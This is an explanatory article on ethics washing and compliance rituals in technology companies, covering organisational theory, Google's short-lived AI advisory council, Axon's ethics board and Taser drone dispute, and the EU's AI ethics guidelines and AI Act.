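# Ethics washing and compliance rituals in technology companies

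## What ethics washing and compliance rituals are

Ethics washing is signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. A compliance ritual is a procedure that an organisation carries out and documents because someone requires it, but that has little effect on the decisions it is meant to govern. Both ideas come up often in arguments about technology companies, many of which have introduced ethics boards, ethics teams, workshops, product reviews, audits and public commitments. Each of these is an ethics intervention, an attempt to bring ethical considerations into a company's decisions.

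Suppose a company plans to release a phone app that shares each user's location by default. A review team objects, and the company ships the app with sharing switched off. At another company, a review team writes the same objection about the same kind of app, but a manager files it away and the app ships as designed. Both companies can truthfully announce that an ethics review took place, and someone who reads only the announcements will have trouble telling which company changed its app.

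The "-washing" suffix comes from whitewash, the paint, and became popular after Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" in 1986 to criticise companies that falsely promoted themselves as environmentally friendly.

### Signals, behaviour and intentions

Critics use the term "ethics washing" freely, but few people have defined it carefully. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, the policy scholars Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) searched an academic database in April 2024 and found only 20 English-language documents with the term in their title, abstract or keywords. Fifteen of those defined it. The definitions differed, but the scholars could fit them all into one schema of signalling about ethics plus X, where X is an intention or a behaviour that does not sufficiently match the signal.

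Some writers define ethics washing as a behaviour, in which a company exaggerates or lies about its ethics or fails to do what its own commitments require. Others define it by intention, in which a company talks about ethics for the sake of public relations or to hold off regulation (whether voluntary ethics does displace law is disputed). Both definitions require the company to signal that it is ethical, so a company that treats its users badly and never mentions ethics may be doing wrong, but it is not ethics washing. The charge doesn't depend on any particular moral theory, because the standard is whatever the company has advertised. A firm that promises only to obey the law falls short when it breaks the law. Most AI companies that advertise their ethics promise or imply more than that, and so set themselves a higher standard.

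The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, defines ethics washing as feigning ethical consideration to improve how others see a person or organisation. This is an intention-based account, because feigning is deliberate, and it fits everyday usage, in which the term is partly an accusation of hypocrisy. But intention-based and behaviour-based accounts can classify the same company differently. For example, the members of a company's ethics office might believe in their work and write thoughtful recommendations that no product team reads. Nobody is feigning anything, so this hardly counts as ethics washing on an intention-based account. On a behaviour-based account, it is ethics washing if the company advertises the office as what keeps its products ethical. Conversely, a company might publish a set of principles purely because its press office wants one, and its engineers might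 then follow the principles to the letter. That is ethics washing on the intention-based account but not on the behaviour-based one.

Biddle and colleagues identify ethics washing by a company's behaviour because customers, journalists and voters have to judge companies from outside and cannot see their motives. These outsiders can sometimes find out whether an ethics office (a unit that works with other units to align their work with stated ethical values) has the right to refuse a project, whether it has ever done so, and whether other departments do as it asks. Critics of Google's outside council similarly argued in 2019 that nothing would have required the company to take the council's advice.

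Companies hide a good deal of their behaviour. Biddle and colleagues respond to this problem by arguing that advertising creates an obligation. A company that tells the public its ethics office works is obliged to reply in good faith to anyone who asks how. If it replies with only a link to marketing copy, or doesn't reply at all, the person asking has a reason to suspect ethics washing. That reason is not conclusive, since a company might take ethics seriously and still be bad at answering enquiries.

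Biddle and colleagues leave open how much mismatch the word "sufficiently" in the definition requires, and their own examples show why this is hard to settle. In one, an ethics office has real power to review products before release, but the company skips the review whenever a deadline is close. Most products get a proper review, so the office is not a sham, yet the company may still be ethics washing. Whether it is seems to depend on what it advertises, because "we review every product" is false in a way that "we have a review process" is not. A worse example involves co-optation, in which an intervention comes to serve the goals of the organisation it was supposed to question. Here the office makes sure that research subjects give informed consent, but also uses its standing to help cover up misconduct elsewhere in the company. Biddle and colleagues also concede that even a powerless office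 might do some good, since its posters about social responsibility might lead a researcher to think about a harm that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They therefore do not claim that every powerless office amounts to ethics washing.

### The public and the official with a form

An intervention that changes no decisions can still benefit a company in ways that depend on the audience. With the public, it provides reputational cover. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, uses the term ethics washing for cases where ethics serves as a reputational asset but binds nobody. Ethics then consists of values pages and principles documents, while product roadmaps, release cycles and partnerships shape decisions. Companies also tend to favour mild words like "safety" and "trust" over openly political talk of justice, which can be more disruptive inside an institution.

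A compliance ritual has a smaller audience, perhaps one regulator, funder or manager who has to collect a form. A BMJ blog post on ethics washing in research describes an example. A research team is sure that its project raises no ethical issues, but "we need an ethics advisor because the funding organization asks for it". The team won't set aside money for the advice because it considers other spending more necessary. The post calls this ethics washing, and the label fits if the team goes on to boast about its adviser. But the request itself has little to do with public image, since the team is looking for an adviser to satisfy its funder.

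The distinction matters mostly because it affects what a sceptic ought to check. Reputational cover involves a public claim, which the sceptic can compare with the product. A ritual may involve no public claim, so the sceptic should check whether the procedure could have changed anyone's decision, and whether it ever has.

Many interventions serve both regulators and the public. A company might commission an audit because a law demands it, file the report with the regulator, and quote the most flattering line in a press release. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) links the growth of ethics committees, audit procedures and reporting systems to rising expectations from regulators, investors, clients and the public. According to the paper, many of these structures remain disconnected from important decisions, as when a committee has no veto or a principle is not enforced. The paper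 also suggests, as a proposition still to be tested, that regulatory pressure increases the number of visible structures without a proportionate gain in control over operations.

People who want something better than ethics washing or compliance rituals often call it responsible innovation. The most cited version, which Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten published in 2013, has four dimensions to build into research and product development. Anticipation means considering possible social and ethical effects early, along with the uncertainties. Reflexivity means that an institution examines its own assumptions and the limits of its knowledge. Inclusion means bringing in people from outside, and responsiveness means changing course based on what the institution learns from the other three. A company could write up the foreseeable harms, hold a reflective workshop and invite outsiders without changing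 a product, but it would then lack responsiveness.

### Why organisations keep structures that change little

Sociologists and accounting scholars described these patterns long before technology companies had ethics teams. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why organisations have so much formal structure if it does so little to coordinate their work. The standard theory held that departments, charts and written rules exist because they coordinate work, but researchers who studied real organisations kept finding rules that people broke, decisions that nobody carried out, and inspections too vague to control much.

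Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures to gain legitimacy. A society comes to take for granted that a proper organisation has certain parts, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan called these expectations myths because people accept them without checking whether the parts do any good. Having the parts makes it easier for an organisation to raise money and keep the trust of its staff, while lacking them makes it look negligent. Their simplest example is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs to avoid a charge of negligence, or in the extreme case closure by the state, whether or not anyone enforces the rule.

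General rules fit particular jobs badly, and rules from different parts of society contradict one another. Enforcing them strictly would get in the way of the job and put the mismatch on record. So the organisation lets its daily work diverge from its formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It keeps the policies for outsiders to see, staff do what the situation calls for, and inspection becomes a ceremony. Decoupling can mean a lasting gap between formal policy and daily work, as when people smoke under a no-smoking sign, or between daily work and the stated goal. Meyer and Rowan wrote that hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information about cure rates, so every doctor could follow procedure perfectly without anybody learning whether it heals people.

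None of this requires anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent", and that people who commit themselves to the facade also commit themselves to making things work behind it. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments tend to cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is more stable than constant inspection. The theory predicts hollow structures with sincere people inside them, which is another reason to judge companies by their behaviour.

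It also suggests where to expect them. When buyers can easily judge an output, they gain the right to inspect it, and efficiency often decides who succeeds. When an output is hard to judge, as with schooling, confidence replaces inspection. Judging the ethical quality of software seems much more like judging schooling than judging a car. Still, the 1977 paper is theoretical. It set out propositions for others to test and took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations are, on balance, bad for society.

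Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied what happens when the outside expectation is a statute. Her 1992 article, the subject of a podcast episode in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, dealt with the US Civil Rights Act. The Act made it illegal to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it, and many adopted measures that outsiders could see, such as a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy. Symbolic compliance means answering a legal demand with visible structures that look lawful, whether or not they achieve the law's aim. The definition includes structures that work, since some grievance procedures do help the people who use them.

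*When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 article by Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, examined how judges treated these structures in a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' own structures over that period, and in the end inferred from the mere presence of a policy or procedure that the employer had not discriminated. It also found that they were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs lacked clout. Edelman calls this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the law takes part of its content from the organisations it regulates. Employers devise a structure in response to a vague law, managers and lawyers come to regard the structure as what the law requires, and eventually judges do as well.

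This makes an outside critic's job harder than plain decoupling does. Under the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, a determined inspector could at least compare the policy with the work, but once a court accepts the policy as proof, that comparison may never happen. The sample of judicial opinions shows how judges reasoned, but not how often their deference let real discrimination pass. The theory also does not rule out that symbolic structures can work. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's 2016 book *Working Law*, treats the conditions under which they might be effective as a question for future research.

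Inspection, the obvious remedy for these problems, can itself become a ritual. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made roughly this argument in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He observed that since the early 1980s auditing in the United Kingdom and North America had spread far beyond company accounts, into medicine, the environment, teaching and many other fields. He attributed this growth to political demands for accountability, and doubted that audits could deliver what people had come to expect of them.

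Much work is too complicated or too scattered for an auditor to observe directly, so the auditor examines the organisation's own controls and the records they leave. The organisation knows this and arranges its work to leave the right records. An auditor of university teaching, for instance, can confirm that a department has written down its course aims, collected feedback forms and minuted the meeting that discussed them. A department can do all of this and still give dreadful lectures, and the paperwork may well have taken time away from teaching.

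Critics wanted to know more about how such effects persist and change. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) points to an answer in his model of the audit trail as a "formative process", which he published more than twenty years after the book. An audit trail is the chain of records that lets someone reconstruct what an organisation did. The model focuses on small routines inside organisations, where keeping such a trail can alter the work it records. A reviewer who has to document each step of a review may begin to plan the review around the documents, without ever deciding to evade anything.

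## External ethics boards at Google and Axon

Google and Axon, an Arizona company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, each recruited a panel of outsiders in the late 2010s to advise it on the ethics of AI. Both boards consisted largely of academics and other experts and had no authority to stop a product. Google dissolved its board after nine days, before the first meeting. Axon's board lasted four years and arguably kept face recognition off the company's cameras for even longer. It collapsed in 2022, when Axon announced an armed drone weeks after most of the board had advised against a much more limited version.

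### Google's nine-day council

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after a backlash over its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles governed the company's research and products and, among other things, barred it from using AI to develop weapons (Reuters, 2019). 9to5Google (2019) described three internal groups that applied them: a "responsible innovation team" for daily work and first assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases.

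Google set up the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to add outside views. Kent Walker, who ran Google's global affairs, announced it on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Its eight members would consider difficult questions that arose under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council would meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

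Biddle and colleagues point out that the members would have been unpaid and that Google's developers would have been free to ignore their recommendations. Walker said at the launch that Google wanted to "see what agenda they want to set", so the members might have had some freedom over what to discuss.

The objections that ended the council were mostly about its membership. On 1 April a group of Google employees published an open letter calling on the company to remove James, whose views they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", according to Fortune (2019). Almost a thousand people, including Google staff, academics and others in the industry, signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). On 4 April Google wrote in a note added to its announcement that the council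 could not function as the company had wanted "in the current environment", so it was ending the council and would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

Critics have since treated the council as a textbook case of ethics washing. That complaint is different from the one about James, because Google could have replaced her with somebody every employee admired and the council would still have had no authority. The case is good evidence of how a company can design a weak board. Because the council never met, nobody knows how Google would have treated its advice, and there is almost nothing to learn from the case about how such a board performs. Nobody had promised the council the power to change Google's decisions, but the case does show that employees and academics could change one with a few days of pressure.

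In February 2025 Google revised its AI Principles and removed the pledge not to develop weapons. An advisory council could have objected to the change but could not have prevented it. The removal also shows a limit of judging companies by their own advertised standards. A Google weapons project in 2019 would have been a plain case of ethics washing because it broke a public promise, but the same project after February 2025 would break no such promise. People who think Google should stay out of weapons work now have to argue for that directly instead of citing the pledge.

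### Axon's board before the drone

Axon, called Taser until 2017, set up its AI ethics board in April 2018. In its first report, the board said its purpose was to guide and advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". The board had more support than Google's council would have had. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school, ran the meetings, did research and drafted the reports. According to Biometric Update, Axon promised at the launch to publish one or two reports a year on the board's work. The board had released three by the time it reviewed the drone.

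The Axon board gave its best-known advice in 2019, on face recognition in police body cameras. A camera with this feature compares the faces of people near an officer with a list of people the police are looking for. Studies had found that the technology made more mistakes with some groups than others, and it worked less well on live video than on posed photographs. The board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and Axon announced that it would leave the feature out.

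The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) also credits the board with influencing Axon's decisions to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media and to support laws on licence plate readers. It adds that Axon sometimes rejected the board's advice. These are the members' own claims, and people tend to overrate their influence, but the members were resigning in anger and had little reason to flatter the company.

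### The Taser drone

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a plan for a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot and fire remotely. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the former members' account of what followed. A Taser reaches 25 feet at most, so an officer who faces an armed person often uses a gun instead. US police were shooting and killing more than a thousand people a year, and a Taser on a drone might save some of them. The board decided to examine only this use, which it found the most persuasive, and only as a small pilot.

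The members spent more than a year on the question, beginning by writing the safeguards they would want in an ideal pilot. A supervisor would have to confirm that a shot was within the rules before the weapon unlocked. The local legislature would have to authorise the programme, the public would be able to see video of each incident, and Axon would disable the drones of any police force that misused them. In May 2022, the members voted eight to four against Axon going ahead, even if it adopted every safeguard.

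The four members in favour thought the safeguards reduced the dangers enough to justify trying the drone in a few cities, given how many lives were at stake. The other eight accepted that Axon was willing to adopt the safeguards but doubted they would work in American policing as it is. Police departments often fail to enforce their own policies, and officers who break them almost never pay damages themselves. The country has some 18,000 police agencies of very uneven quality, and many officers fired by one agency find work at another. Some of the eight also worried that if a careful pilot succeeded, Axon would go on to sell the drone to much less careful departments.

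Evidence about ordinary Tasers was inconclusive. A literature review paid for by Axon found only three studies that tried to measure how Tasers affect the use of force. In Chicago, officers who received Tasers used force about 10% more often overall and did not use their guns less, although overall use of force fell after Axon changed its training materials. A British study found 23% more use of force on shifts with Taser-equipped officers, but it had not assigned the Tasers at random. In Las Vegas, officers used Tasers instead of some of the more serious kinds of force, but only in a training exercise where nobody was in danger.

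The review was serious, and the board members expected to explain their reasoning to Axon and then to the public. Before they could, Axon announced on 2 June 2022, less than three weeks after the vote, that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. The announcement followed the murder of 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The company suggested placing drones in school ceilings and having remote operators launch them with the help of a network of cameras. The board had never evaluated this use, and it had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance.

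Axon told the board's members about the Taser drone shortly before announcing it publicly, and they objected strongly. In The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the board, said he had "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required. In an interview the week of the announcement, included in the Associated Press' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public conversation about school safety.

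Nine of the board's 12 members resigned on 6 June. (The Policing Project's press release that day described a board of 13, but the former members' later report gives 12, which matches the eight-to-four vote.) The nine had always known that their role was advisory, but they could not accept that Axon had bypassed its own commitment to consult them, and had done so while they were urging it not to rush.

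Axon paused the project at around the same time. Friedman and colleagues attribute the pause to the resignations, but Axon also faced public pressure. EFF (2022), a digital rights group that employed one of the nine who resigned, thanked the many people who had complained about the drone on social media. There is no good way to tell how much the resignations and the complaints each contributed.

Axon kept pursuing the idea despite the pause. By January 2023 Smith was talking to teachers and policymakers to make weaponised drones more acceptable. In July 2023 Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone manufacturer. Two months later a spokesperson told The Markup that the company was still exploring a Taser drone but had none for sale.

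Axon set up a new panel, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, in September 2022. Axon called it independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it, and it advised on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup did not find any public reports from the new council or its operating principles on the company's website. The old board's reports had disappeared from the site.

### Face recognition comes back in Edmonton

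On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Alberta, Canada, announced a trial of face recognition on body cameras. Up to 50 officers began using it the next day, according to a police release carried by the Municipal Information Network (2025). The Associated Press reported that the cameras looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants. Officers wearing the cameras did not learn of any matches during the trial, and trained staff reviewed the matches later.

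Smith called the trial "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He said Axon had continued to study face recognition in the lab after 2019 and that the technology had become much more accurate. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle still affect accuracy, and can affect it more for people with darker skin.

Axon may have changed course in good faith after six years, since the board's 2019 objection rested heavily on reliability and a technology can become more reliable. But outsiders need evidence to check whether it has, and Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon should disclose its evaluations. He also objected that police and a vendor were making the decision without debate among local legislators, and said Axon had "found an agency willing to go ahead".

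Edmonton's police commission had reviewed the project in September 2025 and raised no objection, on the grounds that it was only a test. The province's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received a privacy assessment on the day of the announcement, which left her office no time to study it before the cameras went live. McLeod said the law had no exception for pilots, Biometric Update reported. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need her approval.

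A fault stopped the trial's face matching for a week. The police asked for three more weeks in January to make up for it, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. Axon had declined to name the matching software's supplier, which turned out to be Corsight AI. In April 2026 Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto, called the trial probably the riskiest police surveillance programme of its kind she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026). The chair of the police commission was then still expecting a report from the police, and said it would come before any further action.

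McLeod may not be in office to see the matter through. On 23 November 2026, a committee of Alberta's legislature voted to look for a new commissioner, although she had applied for a second term (Farrell, 2026, *Alberta to begin search for new privacy commissioner as UCP deny contract*). The committee's chair did not explain the decision in detail, and nothing public connects it to the trial.

### A test of organisational power

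Biddle and colleagues propose a test for whether an ethics office is more than symbolic. They define power as the ability to get others to do something they would not otherwise do. To apply this definition to departments instead of individuals, they borrow a theory that the organisation researcher David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971. On this theory, a unit has power when other units depend on what it does. This requires the unit to cope with uncertainty for the organisation, be hard to replace, and be central to the organisation's workflow, all of which are matters of degree.

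A company considering face recognition for a camera doesn't know how often the camera will pick out the wrong person on a dark street, what police will use it for, or whether a legislature will ban it. An ethics office copes with this uncertainty only if its judgement affects whether and how the camera reaches the market, so writing a thoughtful memo that nobody acts on is not enough.

How hard an ethics office is to replace depends mostly on the skill of its staff. They need to understand ethics, know enough engineering to see which technical choices could hurt people, and get along with engineers who are in a hurry. Few people can do all of this. If the company could get the same service from its lawyers or a consultant, the office would have little leverage over anyone.

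An office is central if its work connects with that of many other units and the organisation's main business would suffer quickly and substantially if the office stopped working. A payroll department is clearly central, because most employees would stop turning up soon after it stopped paying them. An ethics office could connect with other units by reviewing products before release, placing ethicists in development teams, or running compulsory training, but making the main business depend on the office is much harder.

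Biddle and colleagues turn these ideas into three groups of questions for a journalist, regulator or other investigator. To judge whether the office is really an ethics office, the investigator asks which values it promotes, whether it turns them into specific requirements for developers, how it justifies those requirements, and what protects it from interference. To judge its power, the investigator asks whether projects need its approval, whether it can refuse and ever has, whether other units follow its decisions consistently, and what would go wrong without it. The remaining questions are about resources and oversight, including the office's budget, the number and qualifications of its staff, the information it collects, who can see its records, and whether the company can fire its members or stop them from criticising the company.

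The questions about resources and oversight matter because an office that can refuse a project can still serve ethics washing in three ways. An under-resourced office might use its veto well but only have time to look at a few early research projects in a huge company that advertises all its products as responsible. The company that skips review near a deadline has a selectively committed office, and the one whose office helps to cover up misconduct has a co-opted office.

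### Applying the test to the two boards

Google's council does badly on nearly every question. Its members had rare expertise and were arguably hard to replace, but Google had set up nothing that depended on that expertise. The council had no part in approving products, and four meetings a year would have connected it only loosely with the people who built them. Its closure did not visibly disrupt anything. Biddle and colleagues conclude that the council would have been symbolic. That seems right, though they are judging a design, and Google's executives might have chosen to follow the council's advice, as Axon's did in 2019.

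Axon's board does better, though unevenly. It clearly helped Axon deal with uncertainty by working out how products might go wrong while the company was still deciding what to build. The board was easy to replace as a source of advice, since Axon had another panel in place within about three months, but the company did not replace the public reports or the outside chair.

The board fell short on centrality. It met regularly, and a subcommittee consulted Axon's staff about the drone, so it had some connection to the company's work. But Axon still announced a product without it. The business hardly suffered when the board collapsed, and by August 2023 the company expected more than $1.5 billion in revenue for the year.

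The board's members also faced some restrictions on what they could say. They had signed agreements not to disclose unreleased products, and could write publicly about the drone only because Axon had already made it public. However, Axon had agreed during the review that the board would issue a full report. If the board had some power, it most resembles a selectively committed office, since Axon followed the process for years and dropped it when the chief executive was in a hurry.

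Axon has disclosed little about the new council, which makes it harder to judge and, by Biddle and colleagues' standard, is grounds for suspicion. The company declined to make the council's members available to The Markup and did not directly answer when asked whether the council was advising on the drone.

Even a powerless office might do some good, so the test could be too demanding. Biddle and colleagues answer that such an office still isn't doing the job the company advertises. That is reasonable when a company presents its ethics office as the reason to trust its products, because an occasional useful suggestion falls far short of that.

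The objection is harder to answer in the case of Axon's board. The board barely meets the centrality condition, yet it seems to have changed what Axon did. If so, it had power in the simple sense that Biddle and colleagues start from, even though it lacked power by the test they build on that sense.

Axon's decision to leave out face recognition is weaker evidence of the board's influence than it seems, because Axon might have made the same decision without the board. The technology was unpopular and error-prone in 2019. By Smith's own account, it needed years more work before it was ready for a real-world trial, so Axon may have lost little by following the board's advice. Motorola, Axon's closest competitor, also says that it has held back from using face recognition to identify people proactively, on ethical grounds. The board probably still had some influence, since Axon also withdrew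 the social media tool after the board objected to it.

Biddle and colleagues write that a unit has power if it meets each condition to any degree above zero, so one could also argue that the board was slightly central and that this is enough. But almost any office that meets with other departments could then pass, and the test would no longer be much use for finding symbolic offices.

The test seems better understood as a measure of how well an office's influence would survive a conflict with the people who run the company. Axon's board was influential while Smith was willing to listen. When he wasn't, its members could only seek publicity or resign, and once they had resigned they could not use that option again in a later dispute.

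This reading also helps explain why centrality requires that closing an ethics office impede the company's work. Closing an office that often says no would normally speed the work up, so the requirement makes sense only if somebody else insists on the office's approval. Biddle and colleagues suggest that customers could refuse to buy products that nobody has reviewed, governments could require a review by law, or investors, executives and employees who are hard to replace could threaten to leave. Google's employees exerted this kind of pressure in 2019, but they used it against the council's membership. Axon's customers were police agencies, and none is known to have made the board's approval a condition of purchase. By the time of the Edmonton trial, the old board no longer existed, and Friedman was making his objections to reporters.

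## The European expert group on AI and the claim that ethics replaces law

Google and Axon recruited outsiders to advise them. In 2018 the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, recruited a group to write ethics guidelines for AI. One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, later accused industry of using such ethics debates to delay regulation. If he was right, the harm extended well beyond one company's products, because a law would have bound every company. The EU passed the AI Act in 2024, which is some evidence against his charge.

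### How the red lines disappeared

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members. Metzinger (2019), in slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, lists 23 from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society, and notes that only four were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, a news article based on interviews with members, include lobbying associations and count 26 members from industry, half the group. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on the supervisory board of the software company SAP, which also had one of its AI experts in the group.

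The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to draft "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The two held several workshops. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

According to Metzinger, the industry members then pressed the group to delete the term from the whole document. Neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final guidelines, which the Commission published on 8 April 2019. The guidelines instead advise developers to weigh up and document "tensions" between ethical principles. A red line would stop a company from selling a citizen-scoring system, while the advice on tensions would let it go ahead once it had written down its reasons. Metzinger's slides mention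 that some situations may offer no ethically acceptable trade-off, but under voluntary guidelines the company decides whether it is in such a situation.

Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC in the group, gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account, saying that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby Digitaleurope, had made sure the term was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A third member organisation, the digital rights group Access Now, said it had also objected to industry's dominance and pushed for red lines, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. These accounts all come from the losing side, so they are better evidence of what happened to the text than of why industry wanted it changed.

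Industry shared responsibility for the deletions with academics, and it was divided. Bergmann, who worked for a company, helped to draft the red lines. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of human control, and kept the topic only in a footnote. Klöver and Fanta reported that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, whom Google had just picked for its short-lived council, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed.

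In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, a newspaper article published the same week as the guidelines, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best document in the world on the subject. He dismissed their central idea, "trustworthy AI", as "conceptual nonsense" in a passage that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy company with reliable AI will just be better at behaving badly. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) shared this disappointment. Haggstrom had worked with Metzinger on passages that did not make it into the final version. He also quoted Metzinger's more generous view that the abstract principles were acceptable and that the losses were in long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

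Klöver and Fanta found the guidelines much more specific than earlier voluntary codes, for instance in including advice that developers assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build anything. But a company that ignored this advice would face no legal consequences.

### Wagner's argument

Metzinger's slides define ethics washing as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. This is narrower than the usual meaning because it concerns one motive, and a company could do this while keeping every promise it had made. The idea was already in circulation. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) made the fullest early case for it and credited the term "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in May 2018.

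Wagner observes that technology policymakers agree something must be done but not on what. This makes ethics attractive, because it looks like a concrete policy but requires little of anyone. Governments that are unable or unwilling to regulate can endorse it, and companies can use it to make the self-regulation they already prefer look better.

His next premise is that an ethical framework meant to go beyond the law can also become an excuse for ignoring it. He describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethical the company was. DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and she blamed the British government for that.

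The Commission had announced that its guidelines would build on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why, if it aimed to protect those rights, it did not simply call for their implementation. People can in principle go to court over violations of their fundamental rights, but not over breaches of voluntary guidelines. Presenting rights as ethical advice therefore turns them into what he calls "potential fundamental rights". The Commission threatened stricter rules without saying what would trigger them, and Wagner infers that companies would probably have to violate the guidelines often and publicly before it acted. He concludes that when ethics replaces regulation or rights, everyone is worse off, including people who take ethics seriously.

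The question about the Charter is the weakest step in the argument. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions and national governments, so applying its rights to a software company usually takes further legislation. That makes the Commission's turn to ethics easier to understand, but it also supports Wagner's view that the Commission should have been working on legislation.

Wagner doesn't reject ethics. He offers six minimum criteria for telling a "thick" approach from a "thin" one:

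- early and regular participation by outsiders
- independent external oversight
- transparency about why decisions were taken
- a stable list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing them
- no substitution of ethics for fundamental or human rights
- a clear statement of what happens when the commitments conflict with the law

The expert group did reasonably well on participation, since it consulted the public on a draft. It did badly on transparency, because outsiders had to rely on members who talked to journalists to learn how the red lines had disappeared. The guidelines gave nobody the job of checking whether companies followed them.

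### What the AI Act banned

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years after the guidelines, and its final text appeared in July 2024. The Act originally banned eight practices, and a ninth ban took effect in December 2026. If the claim is that ethics talk prevents law, it failed in this case.

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the banned practices, and some of them resemble the red lines that the expert group had dropped from its guidelines. The Act bans social scoring. It also bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions for some serious crimes and threats. It treats other remote identification as a high-risk use that companies may sell if they meet certain obligations. For covert AI systems, the Act mostly requires disclosure, though it bans harmful manipulation and deception. Military AI falls outside the Act,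 so the red line on autonomous weapons has no counterpart.

None of this shows that Metzinger was wrong about motives, since an attempt to head off a law can fail. The claim that ethics talk delayed the law is harder to assess. The expert group was also supposed to recommend how the EU should regulate AI, but Klöver and Fanta reported that those discussions stopped in November 2018 because of fears that the guidelines would be late. They were still on hold when the guidelines came out about five months later. The pause suited Digitaleurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But five months in an advisory group cannot account for most of the nearly six years between the guidelines and February 2025, when the first bans took effect. Nobody knows how quickly the Commission would have moved without the group. The EU still produced what the Commission calls the world's first comprehensive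 law on AI, which would be surprising if its ethics debate had been unusually effective at delaying regulation.

The guidelines clearly influenced the law's language. The Commission says the Act aims to foster "trustworthy AI", the phrase Metzinger had ridiculed. After the Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020, however, he and another member of the group, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that it had failed to listen to its own experts. According to a summary by Peschl, they found the ethical dimension almost absent from the White Paper. If ethics had been a substitute for law, one would not expect it to receive less attention as legislation approached.

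### The postponement of 2026

Most of the AI Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026. The main exception is the obligations for high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or assesses credit. These were due to apply on the same day, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation, the digital omnibus on AI. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

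One official reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. Without those standards, it has to work out for itself what the Act requires. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026.

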